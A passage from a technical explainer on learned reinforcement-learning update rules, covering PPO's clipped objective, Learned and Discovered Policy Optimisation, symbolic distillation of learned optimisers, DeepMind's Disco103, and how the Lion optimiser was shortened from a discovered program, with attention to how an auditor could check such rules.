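Here clip moves r to the nearest value inside the range, and ε is often 0.2. With that ε and A = 1, the objective rises with r up to 1.2 and is then flat, so making the action still more likely gains nothing. For A = −1, it is flat below r = 0.8. The minimum matters when an action's probability has moved the wrong way. With A = 1 and r = 0.7, the clipped term is a constant 0.8, but r·A is only 0.7, so the minimum selects r·A and the update can still raise r.

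*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also takes PPO's clipped objective as its starting point.

A flat objective stops pushing the ratio further out, but the ratio can still move. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all their test tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. All actions share the same network weights, so an update made for one action can push the ratio of another further out. The conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of their samples, depending on the task. Their remedy, called rollback, reverses the slope of the objective outside the range, which pushes the ratio back.

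### Penalties that come with a guarantee

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, showed that PPO's objective is the same as r·A minus a penalty:

f(r, A) = ReLU( (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))·A )

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. At A = 1 and r = 1.5, the penalty is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so r·A − f is 1.2, which equals the clipped objective.

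This penalty is an example of a drift function, a measure of how much it costs to move from the old policy to a new one. A valid drift function meets three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the policy has not changed, which for each action means r = 1.
- Its slope is also zero at that point.

Kuba and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this form never lowers the policy's expected return, or average total reward, from one update to the next, and that it converges to the best possible return. Keeping the old policy scores zero, because its actions have an average advantage of zero and its penalty is zero. The best new policy must therefore score at least zero. Since its penalty can't be negative, its average advantage can't be negative either.

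The penalty's zero slope at r = 1 prevents the algorithm from getting stuck. Suppose the penalty were 0.5·|r − 1|, which has a sharp corner at r = 1. For an action with A = 0.3, raising r from 1 to 1.1 would gain 0.03 but incur a penalty of 0.05, so the policy would stay where it was even though a better one was available. With a zero slope, the gain from a small enough step in a good direction always exceeds the penalty.

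The proof assumes exact updates, whereas real programs take a few gradient steps on a sample of experience with estimated advantages. It also takes the reward as given, so it guarantees only that the policy keeps getting better at earning that reward, even if the reward is flawed.

### Training a network to be the penalty

Lu and colleagues made f a neural network. From r and A they computed eight inputs, such as 1 − r, (1 − r)²·A and A·log(r), all of which are zero at r = 1. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units and 1,152 weights in total. It had no bias terms, so its output was also zero at r = 1. A final ReLU, shifted by one millionth, kept the penalty from going negative and made it flat at r = 1. They also added PPO's penalty inside this ReLU so that training began close to PPO. If PPO's penalty had been optimal, the network could have learned to add nothing to it.

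Lu and colleagues meta-trained with evolution strategies, which need only the final score of each agent's training run. Ordinary gradient descent would have required tracing each weight's effect through the whole run. Researchers usually make this feasible by cutting the run short, which biases the result.

1. Make 32 altered copies of the network by adding random noise to its weights. The copies come in pairs, with the same noise added to one and subtracted from the other.
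2. Use each copy as the penalty while training a new agent from start to finish. The task was Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax.
3. Measure the return F that each finished agent earns.
4. Average F·z/σ over the copies, where z is a copy's noise and σ is the size of the noise. This estimates the direction in which the weights should move to raise the return.
5. Move the weights that way and repeat.

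The 672 rounds came to about 21,500 complete training runs and took two days on four GPUs. They named the result Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). LPO-Zero, a larger network trained without the head start from PPO, did much worse. It had learned to clip, but only for negative advantages.

### Reading the heat map

LPO depends on only two numbers, so one plot can show all its behaviour over a chosen range. Lu and colleagues drew a heat map with r on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical axis, coloured by the slope of r·A − f with respect to r. An update makes the action more likely where the slope is positive and less likely where it is negative. Lu and colleagues based the formula on two features.

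The lower left contains bad actions that have already become less likely. PPO's slope is zero here once r is below 1 − ε. LPO's slope was positive in roughly the same region, so updates made these actions more likely again. Lu and colleagues recognised this as rollback, which Wang and colleagues had applied to both good and bad actions. LPO used it only for bad ones. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a way to keep exploring actions that currently look poor.

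The upper right contains good actions that have already become more likely. PPO's slope drops to zero at 1 + ε, whereas LPO's fades gradually and reaches zero only for the most extreme advantages. Lu and colleagues suggest that these extremes may be estimation errors, in which case it would be sensible to ignore them.

The penalties they had trained on other Brax tasks generally looked similar, so the two features are less likely to be quirks of a single run.

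### The formula

The closed form has one line for each sign of the advantage:

f = ReLU( (r − 1)·A − α·tanh((r − 1)·A/α) ) when A ≥ 0

f = ReLU( log(r)·A − β·tanh(log(r)·A/β) ) when A < 0

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Lu and colleagues call the algorithm that uses it Discovered Policy Optimisation. They shorten the name to DPO, an abbreviation that usually means Direct Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for training language models on preference pairs.

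Both lines subtract a softly capped version of a quantity from the quantity itself. The two almost cancel for small changes, so the penalty is tiny. For large changes, the capped version stops growing, so the penalty grows as fast as the quantity.

For a good action with A = 1 and r = 1.5, the penalty is 0.5 − 2·tanh(0.25) = 0.5 − 0.490 = 0.010, compared with 0.3 for PPO with ε = 0.2.

For a bad action with A = −1 and r = 0.5, log(r)·A is 0.693, so the penalty is 0.693 − 0.6·tanh(1.155) = 0.201. The penalty's slope is (A/r)·tanh²(1.155) = −2 × 0.672 = −1.343. The slope of the whole objective is A minus the penalty's slope, or −1 + 1.343 = +0.343. An update therefore pushes the action's probability back up, whereas PPO's slope is zero.

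| A | r | PPO's penalty | Slope of PPO's objective | Formula's penalty | Slope of the formula's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.201 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The formula also reproduces the way LPO treats extreme advantages. At r = 1.1, the slope is 2.93 for A = 3 and 1.00 for A = 1, so the better action gets the stronger push. At r = 2, the order reverses, with slopes of 0.54 for A = 3 and 0.79 for A = 1.

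An auditor can work out from the formula where rollback starts. For A = −1, the slope changes sign at r ≈ 0.56, so updates lower the action's probability to about 56% of its old value and resist any further fall. The turning point is about 0.41 for A = −0.5 and 0.70 for A = −2. Lu and colleagues place LPO's rollback roughly below 1 − ε, or 0.8 if ε = 0.2. Their description is too loose to prove a mismatch between the formula and the network, but the turning points give an auditor specific values at which to compare the two.

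Rollback slows the loss of an action but does not prevent it. The next round of training measures r relative to the new policy, so a probability of 0.20 can fall to 0.11 in one round and to 0.06 in the next.

### Proving that the formula is a valid drift

The proof that the formula meets the three conditions is short.

- ReLU never returns a negative number, so the penalty is never negative.
- At r = 1, both r − 1 and log(r) are zero. Since tanh(0) is also zero, each line gives zero.
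- Inside the ReLU, the slope is A·tanh²((r − 1)·A/α) when A ≥ 0 and (A/r)·tanh²(log(r)·A/β) when A < 0. Both are zero at r = 1. The ReLU either leaves the slope alone or replaces it with zero, so the penalty is flat there.

For a good action, the slope of the whole objective is A·(1 − tanh²((r − 1)·A/α)) when r is above 1, and A when r is below 1. This slope is always positive, so a good action's own term in the objective never pushes that action's probability down.

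Anyone who wants a distilled penalty to keep the guarantee has to check that it still meets the conditions. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* distilled LPO networks automatically and kept similar returns, but one of its formulas can be negative, so as printed it is not a valid drift function.

The conditions are fairly broad. PPO's penalty meets them, and LPO's does too because Lu and colleagues designed its network to meet them. The proof therefore shows that the formula belongs to the same broad family as LPO, but not that it closely matches LPO.

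### Returns and entropy

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation on several Brax tasks, with ten random seeds each. LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation beat PPO on most tasks, although LPO had been trained only on Ant and both used settings chosen for PPO. Discovered Policy Optimisation matched LPO. Both also beat PPO on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, again with PPO's settings. Lu and colleagues warn that the approach could overfit to details of the code, because they built LPO on Brax's version of PPO, which was designed for speed.

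Equal returns are evidence that the formula performs as well as the network, but not that it works the same way. The paper also compares policy entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions. On Ant, entropy fell during training under all three methods but stayed significantly higher under LPO and Discovered Policy Optimisation than under PPO. This is somewhat better evidence that the formula resembles the network, because it reflects the agents' behaviour as well as their returns.

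Lu and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to rollback and the gradual treatment of good actions. The higher entropy would have been hard to predict from the formula alone. At A = −1 and r = 0.7, PPO's slope is zero but the formula's is −0.59, so the formula still lowers the probability of a bad action after PPO has stopped doing so. The overall effect depends on how often each ratio occurs in training, which has to be measured.

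### The spikes the formula leaves out

LPO's heat map also showed spikes in the slope close to r = 1, in the upper-left quadrant (good actions that have become less likely) and the lower-right quadrant (bad actions that have become more likely). The last two rows of the table come from these quadrants. The formula's penalty is exactly zero throughout both, so it omits the spikes. Lu and colleagues tried adding the spikes to the formula, but performance did not improve. They speculate that the spikes are mostly artefacts of how they parameterised the network.

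That test suits a designer, who wants a short rule that trains good agents and can drop any part that doesn't help. An auditor needs to know what LPO does, and the spikes are part of that even if they don't raise the return. The slope determines how much weight an update gives to each recorded action, so a spike changes which experiences shape the policy. Two agents can earn the same return but behave differently in ways the reward doesn't measure.

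Every round of updates begins with all ratios at exactly 1, so the ratios of many recorded actions probably pass close to the spikes. Adding the spikes to the formula shows only whether the formula benefits from them, so someone would have to remove them from LPO to learn what they do there.

There are still good reasons to think Lu and colleagues were right. The hidden units in LPO use tanh, which is steepest when its input is zero. All eight inputs are zero at r = 1 and the network has no bias terms, so all 128 units are at their steepest there. Such a network could easily produce spikes near r = 1 that serve no purpose. LPO-Zero, whose hidden units used ReLU, had no such spikes, but it performed much worse, so their absence is weak evidence that they are useless.

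The spikes may also be harmless. The penalty is zero at r = 1 and can't be negative, so if it changes as r moves away from 1, it must rise at first. A rising penalty pushes r back towards 1, as the advantage already does in these two quadrants. Near r = 1, the spikes should therefore only strengthen a correction that PPO also makes.

The omission matters only if someone keeps using LPO and treats the formula as a description of it. An auditor in that position could settle most of the question with little effort. Lu and colleagues judged the resemblance from heat maps and returns and reported no numerical measure of fidelity, but one is easy to compute with only two inputs. A grid with r from 0 to 3 and A from −3 to 3, in steps of 0.01, has about 180,000 points, which a network this small can evaluate quickly. The auditor could then set LPO's penalty to zero in the two quadrants, train agents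 with and without the change, and compare their behaviour as well as their returns. Lu and colleagues also trained penalties on other sets of inputs, and the spikes should look different in those networks if they come from the choice of inputs.

### A missing input

The formula and LPO are also both limited by having no information about how far training has progressed. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave LPO the fraction of training completed as an extra input and meta-trained it on a single MinAtar game. The new version significantly outperformed both LPO and PPO on a wide range of Brax and MinAtar tasks.

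At the start of training, its heat map resembled LPO's, with rollback for bad actions and no clipping for good ones. By the end, there was rollback for good actions and no clipping for bad ones. The average slope also changed from positive to negative, so updates encouraged the policy to spread its probability over many actions early in training and discouraged this later.

As with the hidden clock in recurrent optimisers, a formula without time as an input can't describe this network. Such a formula, fitted to records from a whole training run, would blend two opposite rules. Jackson and colleagues say that automating the discovery of learning algorithms reduces people's knowledge of the learning process and calls for extra monitoring, such as their heat maps. For a rule like theirs, an auditor would need heat maps from several stages of training, because the first one alone would mislead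 them about how the rule treats good actions at the end of training.

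## Learned rules with many inputs, where formulas failed

LPO takes only two inputs, but most learned rules take more. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried automatic symbolic distillation on a range of rules. It worked for LPO and failed for an optimiser with eight inputs.

### The rules and the methods

Besides LPO, the comparison covered three designs:

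- **No Features** is a simple optimiser with eight inputs: a weight's current value, its gradient, and six running averages of past gradients over different spans.
- **OPEN** (Optimisation for Plasticity Loss, Exploration and Non-stationarity) is an optimiser built for the difficulties of reinforcement learning. It also receives the progress of training, the time spent on the current batch of data, the depth of the weight in the network, the activity of the neuron that the weight feeds, and a random number that encourages exploration. It takes the size and sign of each gradient and average separately, which brings the total to 20 inputs. One version has a recurrent memory and one doesn't.
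- **LPG** (Learned Policy Gradient) replaces the whole policy update. It is recurrent, with 19 inputs and about 200,000 weights, compared with about 1,000 for OPEN.

Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of producing such rules:

1. Meta-train a neural network.
2. Distil that network into another of the same size.
3. Distil it into a network with layers half as wide.
4. Distil it into a formula with PySR.
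5. Ask a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write a new rule as code. The model starts from a hand-written rule, sees how well each attempt scores, and tries again, for some tens of attempts.

They left out direct searches for programs as too inefficient.

They meta-trained LPO and the two memoryless optimisers twice, once on the Ant robot and once on four MinAtar games. They then tested each version on ten environments: the four games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and the survival game Craftax-Classic. They meta-trained LPG on small grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar. For recurrent OPEN, they used an existing optimiser meta-trained on MinAtar.

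The data for the formulas came from querying each teacher on one large batch of artificial inputs. This needs no further simulation and covers more varied cases than records of real training, which can be lopsided. The variety helps an auditor because it gives rare inputs more weight, but it may also make the search for a formula harder. In a real run, a gradient and its running averages tend to move together, so a formula can work with only a few of them.

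PySR could build expressions of up to 40 nodes for LPO and 60 for the optimisers. Goldie and colleagues used the expression with the lowest error because it consistently gave better returns than the one PySR usually selects, which balances accuracy against length.

### Results by number of inputs

| Rule | Inputs | Distilled formula | Code from the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 2 underlying numbers | Returns similar to the network's | Worse on the training tasks, best on new ones |
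| No Features | 8 | Poor; invalid returns on new tasks after MinAtar | Best of all methods |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Failed; nearly constant formulas | Failed |
| Recurrent OPEN | 20, plus memory | Not attempted | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | 19, plus memory | Not attempted | Not attempted |

**Two numbers.** The LPO formula from Ant, with its constants rounded as in the paper, simplifies to

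penalty = [tanh(tanh²(log r)) + 0.98·(log r)²] / max( tanh(0.19·|A|), max(0.5 − A, 1 − r, 0.53)/1.28 )

The penalty meets all three conditions for a valid drift function. Its numerator is never negative and its denominator is always positive, so the penalty can't be negative. The numerator and its slope are also both zero at r = 1.

In the formula, the objective for a good action (A = 1) peaks at r ≈ 1.13, and beyond that point an update pushes the probability back down. For a bad action (A = −1), the turning point is r ≈ 0.79. The formula therefore applies rollback to both, whereas Lu and colleagues found it only for bad actions in the original LPO. This difference may come from the new teacher or from the search. Comparing the formula with the new network at a few values of r and A could show which.

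**Eight inputs.** On Ant, the No Features network itself failed to learn, so the distilled versions had nothing useful to copy. On MinAtar, the formula was

output = max(0, tanh(0.00037·(4.07 + 0.54·g + the sum of four running averages)))

where g is the gradient. On new environments it produced NaN returns. NaN means "not a number", which a computer reports when a calculation overflows or is undefined.

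Goldie and colleagues suggest that eight inputs were already a lot for the search, and they don't explain what caused the invalid values. One obvious defect in the formula is that its output is never negative, so the rule can move weights in only one direction unless other code shifts the result. Even when all gradients are zero, the output is about 0.0015 per step, which adds up to about 1.5 over 1,000 steps.

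**Twenty inputs.** The formula for OPEN from Ant comes to

output = −0.00041 − c·(random number)

where c always lies between 0.00011 and 0.00014, and depends slightly on one long-run average of the gradients. The formula uses two of the 20 inputs and ignores the current gradient, so it can't train anything.

The formula from MinAtar uses five inputs, including the size of the current gradient but not its sign. It leaves out training progress, batch progress, depth and neuron activity, the features that distinguish OPEN from a simpler optimiser. Someone who took the formula as a description of OPEN would conclude that OPEN treats every layer alike and never changes during training. The formula also produced NaN returns on new environments.

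A failed search tends to produce a near-constant formula. The search penalises the squared difference from the teacher's output, and the constant that minimises this penalty is the teacher's average output. If the search finds no combination of inputs that does much better, it ends up close to that average. An auditor who receives a very short formula for a complicated rule should therefore check how much of the variation in the teacher's outputs the formula explains. The paper doesn't report this figure and evaluates the formulas by the returns they produce.

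The evidence for a limit at around eight inputs is thin. Each rule had one meta-training run per training set, so the results rest on six formulas. LPO also differs from the optimisers in more than its number of inputs. Zheng and colleagues had earlier fitted formulas with 20 or more variables, but most of those formulas were close to weighted sums of the same few quantities at different times. A rule whose inputs interact in many different ways is probably harder to distil than one with the same number of inputs and a repetitive structure.

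### Why more inputs make the search so much harder

A PySR expression tree with five variable slots has four operators joining them, each of which can be +, −, × or ÷. There are 14 ways to arrange the branches, 4⁴ = 256 ways to choose the operators, and v⁵ ways to fill the slots from v variables.

| Variables available | Expressions with 5 slots | Expressions with 10 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹² |
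| 8 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 380 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 8.0 × 10³⁴ |

Many of these expressions are equivalent, such as a + b and b + a, but constants and functions like tanh add many more expressions. The count grows exponentially with the size of the tree, because each extra slot multiplies it by at least the number of variables. More inputs raise that multiplier and call for a larger tree. A formula that uses each of 20 inputs once needs 20 slots and 19 operators, or 39 of the 60 nodes allowed. An evolutionary search tries only some of these expressions, but it still has to find a good one among vastly more bad ones.

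The figure of 380 comes from LPG, a recurrent rule with 19 inputs. A formula has no memory, so Zheng and colleagues had given theirs the last 20 values of a single input. Doing the same for every input would produce 380 variables for LPG and 400 for OPEN, a recurrent rule with 20 inputs. A formula that used each of 380 variables just once would need 759 nodes, so Goldie and colleagues did not try to find formulas for these rules.

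A faster search would probably not have found a working formula for recurrent OPEN. Its memory runs through all of training, which can last tens of thousands of steps. Goldie and colleagues distilled it into other recurrent networks, using sequences of 20 and 100 steps, and the copies performed poorly. If a recurrent network can't learn the rule from 100 steps, a formula given only 20 is unlikely to do better. LPG, by contrast, runs for only 20 steps at a time, and network copies of it matched or exceeded the original's average returns on new tasks.

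Goldie and colleagues suggest that a network could first compress the inputs into a few numbers, which would then go into a formula. This would make the search smaller, but the formula would be harder to audit because its variables would be the outputs of another unreadable network.

### Why the formulas earned only a "medium"

Goldie and colleagues subjectively rate interpretability as bad for networks, medium for distilled formulas and good for the language model's code. They rate the formulas as medium because symbolic distillation tends to fill equations with constants that hide what the equations do.

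The LPO formula above is a simplified version. The printed one divides by abs((−0.80)²) / abs(0.50), which equals 1.28. Another formula contains sin(cos(relu(−0.06))), which equals about 0.84. The search keeps these constant expressions because their values are useful, and nothing in the resulting formula distinguishes them from the parts that depend on the inputs.

Algebra can remove constants like these, but it doesn't explain why the denominator of the LPO formula has a floor of 0.53, or show whether the network has anything similar. Some parts of the formula also matter only in a narrow range. For example, when r is close to 1, the tanh(0.19·|A|) term has no effect until A exceeds about 2.3. Choosing the most accurate formula over a shorter one probably made these problems worse.

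### Code from a language model

The language model's rules are much easier to read because they have meaningful names and comments. In one published exchange, the model's first replacement for PPO's penalty crashed. The corrected version applies no penalty until the logarithm of r exceeds a threshold, then applies a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. It scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO. Two later ideas scored 0.941 and 0.630.

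Readable code lets a reviewer catch mistakes before anyone runs it. The optimiser that the model wrote for OPEN's inputs on Ant multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's depth. Depth is 1 in the final layer, so that layer never learns. The optimiser also divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, so it can multiply an inactive neuron's updates by ten million.

Such code is not evidence about the black box, because the language model that wrote it never saw the network or its outputs. The model received an existing algorithm, descriptions of the inputs and the scores of its own attempts, and its task was to raise the score.

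Goldie and colleagues noticed that heat maps of the language model's penalties often looked like those of the networks. This resemblance proves little, because it could come from a shared starting point. The networks began training close to PPO's penalty, and the language model also started from PPO.

The code is useful if a team deletes the network and runs the code instead. Where a good starting algorithm exists, Goldie and colleagues almost always recommend asking a language model for code rather than using symbolic distillation, which makes sense for someone who wants a new rule. The code usually performs somewhat worse than the network on the training tasks. The favourable results also depended on tuning learning rates separately for each environment, an advantage the networks did not have. For recurrent OPEN, the winning code was close to Adam, the algorithm it started from.

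The model's failure with 20 inputs may be out of date. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and current models write far better code.

### DiscoRL

Learned rules were becoming much larger while formulas were failing at eight inputs. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, introduced DiscoRL, a method that learns almost the whole update rule. The first rule it produced, Disco57, was meta-trained on 57 Atari games. Its interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results, was 13.86 in the benchmark's normalised score, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a summary of the paper. This was higher than the score of any published hand-designed rule.

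An agent trained by DiscoRL outputs the usual probabilities for its actions and an estimate of future reward. It also outputs two sets of predictions with no assigned meaning, one about the current situation and one about each possible action. Meta-training determines how they are used.

The update rule is a second network, called the meta-network:

1. The agent acts for a short stretch, and the program records its outputs, its rewards and whether the episode ended.
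2. The meta-network reads this record from the end backwards, so that what happened later can affect its judgement of earlier steps.
3. For each step, it outputs targets: the action probabilities and the predictions that the agent should have produced.
4. Ordinary gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards those targets.

If a DiscoRL agent gives "jump" a probability of 0.20 and the meta-network outputs a target of 0.35, the update makes jumping more likely. PPO would reach a similar result with an explicit formula for advantages and clipping, whereas the rule that produces DiscoRL's target is spread across the meta-network's weights.

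Meta-training runs many agents in different games, estimates how a small change to the meta-network would affect their rewards, and adjusts the network accordingly. Meta-training Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores. Disco103, meta-trained on 103 environments, took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. It scored about the same as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the paper's main comparison, including some that were not used to meta-train either rule.

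Oh and colleagues found that the unnamed predictions had come to contain information about important events some way ahead, such as large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be. According to the paper's summary, the predictions drew on different parts of the screen from those that the policy and the reward estimate relied on. Disturbing the predictions at later steps also changed the targets at earlier ones, so the rule learns partly from its own predictions. Hand-designed methods do something similar with estimates of future reward, a technique called bootstrapping.

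These results show what kind of information the rule uses, but not the function that turns it into targets, so nobody could use them to predict the target for a new case. They also concern Disco57, whereas the released rule is Disco103. DeepMind published Disco103's weights and the code for meta-training and evaluation under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

Nobody appears to have published a formula, program or other symbolic account of either rule. In September 2026, Luo's *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* still called the update machinery of Disco103 "an uninspected black box". The method of Goldie and colleagues would be unlikely to work on it. The meta-network has 754,778 parameters, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a community version of the release. One of the agent's predictions is 600 numbers long, so a 29-step record contains 17,400 numbers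 from that prediction alone.

The fixed design around the meta-network helps an auditor because, whatever the meta-network has learned, it can only set targets for the agent's outputs. In a Nature commentary, Lehman (2025) points out that this choice of search space effectively rules out radically different kinds of reinforcement learning. The targets for action probabilities refer to named actions, so an auditor can log them and look for odd cases. The targets for the unnamed predictions are much harder to check. Lehman also describes language models that write code as an obvious alternative to this kind of meta-training, and they would give the auditor a program to read.

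### Testing Disco103 without a formula

Since the weights are public, outsiders can train agents with Disco103 and change one condition at a time. Luo tested the rule's long-term memory this way. This memory is a recurrent state that persists across updates throughout an agent's training. Luo trained agents on Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects, with the rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Disco103 trained good agents at every scale with its memory intact, but only at scales from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the memory to zero after each update.

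The memory therefore matters most when rewards are small, so a formula that omits it could match the rule well at ordinary reward scales but be badly wrong at small ones.

Luo also transplanted memories between training runs. At the smallest reward scale, an agent that inherited a memory from a run at the largest scale scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 if Luo kept restoring the inherited contents. With a memory from a run at the same scale, the scores were 0.90 and 0.93, respectively. The contents of the memory thus influence what the agent learns, and the wrong contents do lasting damage only if the rule can't revise them.

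*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, November 2026) examines what happens when an agent trained by Disco103 has a partner that is also learning. Disco103 was meta-trained only on agents that learned alone. The study covers more than 1,800 runs on simulated robot tasks and the cooking game Overcooked, and compares Disco103 mainly with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

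A rising team score doesn't show which agent improved. Luo and Li therefore saved both agents before and after training and tested all four pairings. They also tested each trained agent with ten partners it had not trained with. In a short run of a navigation task, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07. When the trained agent was paired again with its original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. With the unfamiliar partners, the return barely changed. Most of the apparent progress came from the partner and from behaviour that worked only within that pair.

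Training eight times longer changed the picture:

| Navigation after about 1.05 million steps | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Return with its own partner | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Gain in return with unfamiliar partners | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Tasks completed with its own partner | 67.7% | 94.5% |
| Tasks completed with unfamiliar partners | 46.1% | 95.0% |

Disco103 achieved the higher return but completed far fewer tasks. A task counts as complete only when both agents are at their goals at the same time. Luo and Li attribute the discrepancy to compromises in which the agents moved closer to their goals without both arriving. An auditor who looked only at return would have preferred the rule that completed fewer tasks.

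A further experiment changed where the partner's training data came from. In the coupled condition, the partner learned from its interactions with the agent under test. In the decoupled condition, it trained just as much but on a separate copy of the task, so it never adapted to that agent. Decoupling raised Disco103's completion rate with unfamiliar partners from 46.1% to 56.3%.

Decoupling the partner helped Disco103 in one task but hurt it in a flocking task, where each agent shelters the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied the strength of the shelter over 288 runs of the flocking task. With a coupled partner, Disco103's average performance during training stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. With a decoupled partner, it fell from −0.17 to −0.49 as the shelter grew stronger.

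In Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their own partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, and their rate of collisions or blockages was 12.8%, compared with 28.1% for MAPPO agents.

These effects would be hard to work out even from a perfect formula for a single update, because they build up over thousands of updates to two agents that influence each other. Behavioural tests measure the effects directly, but only in situations that someone thought to set up, so they could easily miss a response to a rare combination of inputs.

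The test conditions also limit how far the results apply. Disco103 became known for its results with large agents that learned from images over long runs, while most of these tests used small agents and simple tasks. In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), small agents trained by Disco103 beat DQN, a standard method from 2015, on only two of six tasks. When Luo tried the full Atari game Pong, all 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score. Luo concluded that the set-up needed fixing before it could be used to study the rule's memory.

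## Update rules found as programs, and how Lion was shortened

People can run the Disco103 rule but cannot read it. Searching over programs avoids this problem because the result is already code. But these programs are often long and cluttered, so researchers shorten them before publication, which can also remove some of their behaviour.

The best-known example is Lion, an optimiser that Chen, Liang and colleagues found at Google (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). Google uses it in production, for instance in the model that predicts clicks on search ads.

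### The search that found Lion

1. Start with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. Each program receives the model's weights, their gradients, a learning rate and two stored variables. It returns the change to the weights and new values for the stored variables.
2. Pick a program to copy by the same kind of small contest that PySR uses for formulas, then insert, delete or alter one statement in the copy. More than 40 mathematical functions are available.
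3. Score the copy by using it to train a small model, which takes up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip.
4. Add the copy to the population, discard the oldest program and repeat.

One run produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only a tenth needed scoring because software identified the rest as duplicates of earlier ones. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days, about a fortieth of VeLO's total, though the chips may have been different. Random search alone would not have been enough, since the best of two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

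Programs could also become too specialised. In many runs, scores on the small models kept rising while results on a task about 500 times larger got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

### From 21 statements to six

The winning program had 21 statements. In the table, g is the gradient, w is a weight, and m and v are the stored variables. The function interp(x, y, a) returns (1 − a)·x + a·y.

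| | Raw statement (constants rounded) | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `g = clip(g, lr)` | Researchers removed it: no loss of quality |
| 2 | `m = clip(m, lr)` | Software removed it: line 7 overwrites m |
| 3 | `v845 = sqrt(0.627)` | Software removed it: affects no output |
| 4 | `v968 = sign(v)` | Software removed it: affects no output |
| 5 | `v968 = v - v` | Software removed it: affects no output |
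| 6 | `g = arcsin(g)` | Researchers removed it: no loss of quality |
| 7 | `m = interp(g, v, 0.9)` | Kept |
| 8 | `v1 = m * m` | Merged with 13 and 14 into sign(m) |
| 9 | `v = interp(g, m, 1.109)` | Rewritten as interp(g, v, 0.99) |
| 10 | `v845 = tanh(v845)` | Software removed it: affects no output |
| 11 | `lr = lr * 0.000217` | Became an adjustable learning rate |
| 12 | `update = m * lr` | Kept, but moved to the end |
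| 13 | `v1 = sqrt(v1)` | Merged into sign(m) |
| 14 | `update = update / v1` | Merged into sign(m) |
| 15 | `wd = lr * 0.460` | Became an adjustable weight decay |
| 16 | `v1 = square(v1)` | Software removed it: affects no output |
| 17 | `wd = wd * w` | Kept |
| 18 | `m = cosh(update)` | Researchers removed it: the next step overwrites m |
| 19 | `lr = tan(1.457)` | Software removed it: affects no output |
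| 20 | `update = update + wd` | Kept |
| 21 | `lr = cos(v845)` | Software removed it: affects no output |

The software's eight deletions can't change the result, because it traced which statements each output depends on and deleted only the others. It kept line 18 because that line sets m, which is one of the outputs. Chen and colleagues saw that the next step overwrites m before using it, so line 18 can be deleted safely too.

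Lines 8, 13 and 14 divide m by the square root of m², which gives +1 if m is positive and −1 if it is negative. The sign function gives the same results for nonzero m. When m is zero, the raw program divides zero by zero and gets NaN, whereas sign returns 0, so replacing these lines with sign also removes a flaw.

The case for deleting lines 1 and 6 is weaker. Chen and colleagues report no drop in quality without them, but give no figures. Line 1 shrinks the whole gradient whenever its overall length exceeds lr. This also keeps line 6 from failing, because arcsin is undefined outside −1 to 1. For small inputs, arcsin(x) is almost equal to x, and in a large model each weight's share of a clipped gradient is tiny, so line 6 probably changed very little.

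The rewrite of line 9 changed the rule more than the paper suggests. Substituting line 7 into line 9 gives

v ← 0.0018·g + 0.9982·v

Chen and colleagues call the two interpolations equivalent to a single one with a factor of about 0.99, which is 0.9 × 1.1. The raw constants multiply to 0.9982. The rule's memory lasts roughly 1/(1 − factor) steps, so this small change in the factor shortened it from about 560 steps to 100. After 500 steps, a gradient has 41% of its original weight with the raw constants and 0.7% with the published factor.

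### The final rule

The published version has six statements, which fit into three lines. Here m is the only remaining stored variable, called v in the raw program, and λ is the strength of the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

```
u = sign(0.1*g + 0.9*m)
m = 0.01*g + 0.99*m
w = w - lr*(u + λ*w)
```

Take w = 0.5, g = 0.3, m = −0.05, lr = 0.0001 and λ = 1.

- The first line adds 0.03 and −0.045 to get −0.015, so u = −1.
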